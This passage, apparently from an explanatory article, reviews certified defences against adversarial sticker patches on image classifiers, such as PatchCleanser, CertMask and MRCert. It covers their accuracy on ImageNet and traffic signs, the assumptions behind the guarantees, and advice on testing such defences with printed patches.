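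The masks must be large enough that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a 32 by 32 pixel patch on a 224 by 224 pixel image, about 2 percent of the area, a grid of 36 masks needs s = 33, so each mask is 64 by 64 pixels and covers about 8 percent of the image.

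The defence then classifies the picture in two rounds:

1. Apply each of the 36 masks in turn. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each mask whose label differs from the majority and add every possible second mask. If the label stays the same throughout, return it.
3. If no minority label passes this check, return the majority label.

Suppose a sticker makes a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The classifier outputs "stop" when a mask hides the sticker, and "speed limit" under most of the other masks. Adding a second mask to the one that hides the sticker doesn't change the label, because the sticker is already hidden, so the defence returns "stop". If another mask leaves the sticker visible and the classifier outputs "yield", one of the second masks will hide the sticker and change the label to "stop". The defence then discards "yield"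 because the labels disagree.

The guarantee holds because, once a mask covers the whole patch, the attacked picture is identical to the clean picture with the same mask. Developers can therefore test the classifier on a clean, labeled image under all 666 single masks and pairs of masks. If the classifier is right every time, no permitted patch can change its answer for that image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass this check, and accuracy under any permitted attack is at least that high.

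On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues' defence reached 83.9 percent accuracy on clean images, only slightly below the undefended model's 84.8 percent, and 62.1 percent certified accuracy for a patch covering 2 percent of the image. It took about 0.67 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 9 metres. A faster setting took 0.08 seconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3 percent.

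### What the guarantee assumes

The defender has to estimate the size of the largest patch in advance. Overestimating it lowers certified accuracy somewhat, while underestimating it undermines the guarantee, because there may be no mask that covers the whole patch. Certified accuracy falls as the assumed patch grows, to 46.1 percent for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5 percent for one of 112 by 112, a quarter of the image.

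Certified accuracy depends on the shape and number of patches as well as their total area. When Xiang and colleagues allowed any rectangle covering up to 1 percent of the image, including long, thin ones, certified accuracy was 49.8 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for a square. It was 45.8 percent for two squares of 1 percent each and 63.2 percent for one square of 2 percent. These results come from 500 images.

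The single-square guarantee therefore fits the adversarial patch much better than the other two attacks Wu and colleagues studied. The stop-sign attack uses several separate stickers. A rectangle enclosing a pair of glasses is much larger than the frames, and two masks that size would hide much of the face.

The proof also assumes that the patch changes nothing outside its edges. Shadows and changes in exposure break this assumption, just as they break the lower-bound argument for simulations.

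A later defence, *CertMask*, reports certified accuracy of 75.5 percent on ImageNet for a 2 percent patch, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser. It uses only one round of masks, arranged so that a fixed number of them, k, cover any patch. If the labels disagree, it returns a label that appears exactly k times, or the majority label if there is none.

Its theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that the voting rule then picks the right label. Suppose there are 36 masks and k is 6. The six masks that hide the patch give "stop", and so does a seventh that hides most of it. The other 29 give "speed limit". No label appears exactly six times, so the system returns the majority label, "speed limit", which is wrong. Xiang and colleagues added their second round because an attacker can manipulate the labels from every mask that leaves the patch visible. Without a proof for the voting rule,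 75.5 percent is not the same kind of guarantee as 62.1 percent.

### Where certified accuracy stands in 2026

Better training has brought modest gains on ImageNet. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) keeps PatchCleanser's masks but trains the classifier on images with harmful parts blanked out. *CertMask* lists a certified accuracy of 64.9 percent for this kind of training. *PatchCURE* (2023) is designed for speed and can apply the masks to a model's internal features instead of the image.

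PatchCleanser certified very few traffic sign images when it was used with normally trained classifiers. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested it in November 2026 on 43 types of German signs, with a patch covering 2.4 percent of the image. Certified accuracy was 1.7 percent for a small network and 4.8 percent for a larger one, ResNet-50.

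The small network misread about 3 percent of signs when a mask was at the edge of the picture, but 50 to 59 percent with each of the four masks over the centre, which hid the digits or symbol. These errors kept it from certifying any of the 651 speed limit signs.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on signs with two masks, placed more often near the middle of the picture. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5 percent for the small network and 60.0 percent for ResNet-50. With the defence running, ResNet-50's accuracy on clean signs fell from 96.1 to 93.7 percent.

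It is unclear how the retrained models classify speed limit signs when the masks hide the digits. If the digits are completely hidden, the models must identify the correct limit from some other cue, such as a background or colour that happens to correlate with that sign in these photographs. That cue might be missing on another road. Results for speed limit signs alone, from roads outside the data set, would help settle this.

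Another problem is that a certificate applies to a clean test image with a known label. A photograph taken on the street has no label, and the sign in it may already have a sticker on it. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that earlier masking defences cannot certify a photograph in which a patch has fooled the underlying classifier. Without a known label, those defences would have to check that the classifier gives every masked version the same label as the unmasked picture. The check fails because the mask that hides the patch restores the true label, which differs from the wrong label given to the unmasked picture.

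Their own defence uses up to four masks at once. They attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with a patch covering about 0.5 percent of the image. The defence gave the correct label with a certificate for 35.1 percent of the pictures that fooled the underlying classifier. With a patch covering 2 percent of the image, the share was 24.8 percent.

The table compares certified accuracy on clean test images. The patch size is about 2 percent in the ImageNet rows and 2.4 percent in the sign rows.

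| Defence | Images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser's masks, improved training | ImageNet | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| PatchCURE, as run by Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | ImageNet | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| PatchCleanser, normal ResNet-50 | German signs | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet-50 trained with masks | German signs | 93.7% | 60.0% |

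A developer who accepts an alarm instead of the correct label can certify more images. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certification rates of 70.1 and 73.6 percent for two models on ImageNet with a 2 percent patch. An alarm may be enough at a staffed checkpoint, but a driverless car still has to decide what to do. An attacker could also disable the system by constantly setting off alarms.

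Detectors without a guarantee can look almost perfect on patches that were in their training data. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) reports accuracies of 98 percent or more for one combination of methods in that setting, and also tests patches that were absent from training.

They found that image noise makes undefended classifiers even less accurate on patched images. ResNet-50 labeled 60.85 percent of patched images correctly, but only 12.49 percent after they added specks of random noise. They did not report results for noise without a patch, so we don't know how much of the drop the noise alone caused. Still, a test on clean image files leaves out the noise that a real camera adds.

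### Tests on printed objects

The results for DOA, PatchCleanser, CertMask and MRCert come from image files. Saxena and colleagues state that all their patches are digital and leave physical stickers to future work. Kumar and Agarwal also added their patches to existing pictures. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* provides physical evidence from photographs of a printed patch, but for object detectors rather than image classifiers.

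*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026), which also concerns object detectors, notes that earlier defences against physically realizable attacks were tested only against patches. Many of these defences look for a suspicious area and blank it out or paint over it, which makes little sense against a pattern that covers a whole coat or car.

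### How to report a defence

A report on a defence should first give the size, shape and number of patches the developers assumed, in physical units as well as percentages. If a stop sign 76 centimetres wide fills the picture, a square covering 2 percent of it is about 11 centimetres wide. A sticker 15 centimetres wide covers almost 4 percent, so the guarantee does not cover it. The report should also show how accuracy falls as patches exceed the assumed size, as the patch results for DOA do.

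An attack used to test a defence has to be adaptive, meaning that the attacker knows the defence and computes the pattern to defeat the whole system. An adaptive attack on DOA includes choosing the pattern's position and running a longer search than the one used in training. Saxena and colleagues report that their defended ResNet-50 labelled 85.7 percent of patched signs correctly, but they computed those patches against the undefended model. The defended model's accuracy under the worst possible patch of that size therefore lies between 60.0 percent, the certified figure, and 85.7 percent.

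Evaluations should measure clean accuracy on the whole task with the defence switched on. The best DOA model read every unaltered stop sign correctly, so testing stop signs alone would have missed the extra errors on other signs. For a detector, the corresponding figure is the false alarm rate. Evaluations should also report the time per image, because a car may have to skip frames to run a slow defence.

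Yuan and Zhang caution that methods for making patches sturdier do not solve the problem of evaluating them. Testers should therefore check a defence physically by photographing the same printed patch under many conditions with the defence running.

A certified defence allows a stricter check. The tester photographs the clean sign with a camera on a tripod and runs the certification on that photograph. If it passes, the tester sticks a printed patch of the permitted size on the sign and takes a second photograph from the same place. The proof guarantees the correct label as long as only the patch area differs, so even one error would mean that something outside it had changed, such as a shadow or the camera's exposure. Comparing the two photographs should show what changed.
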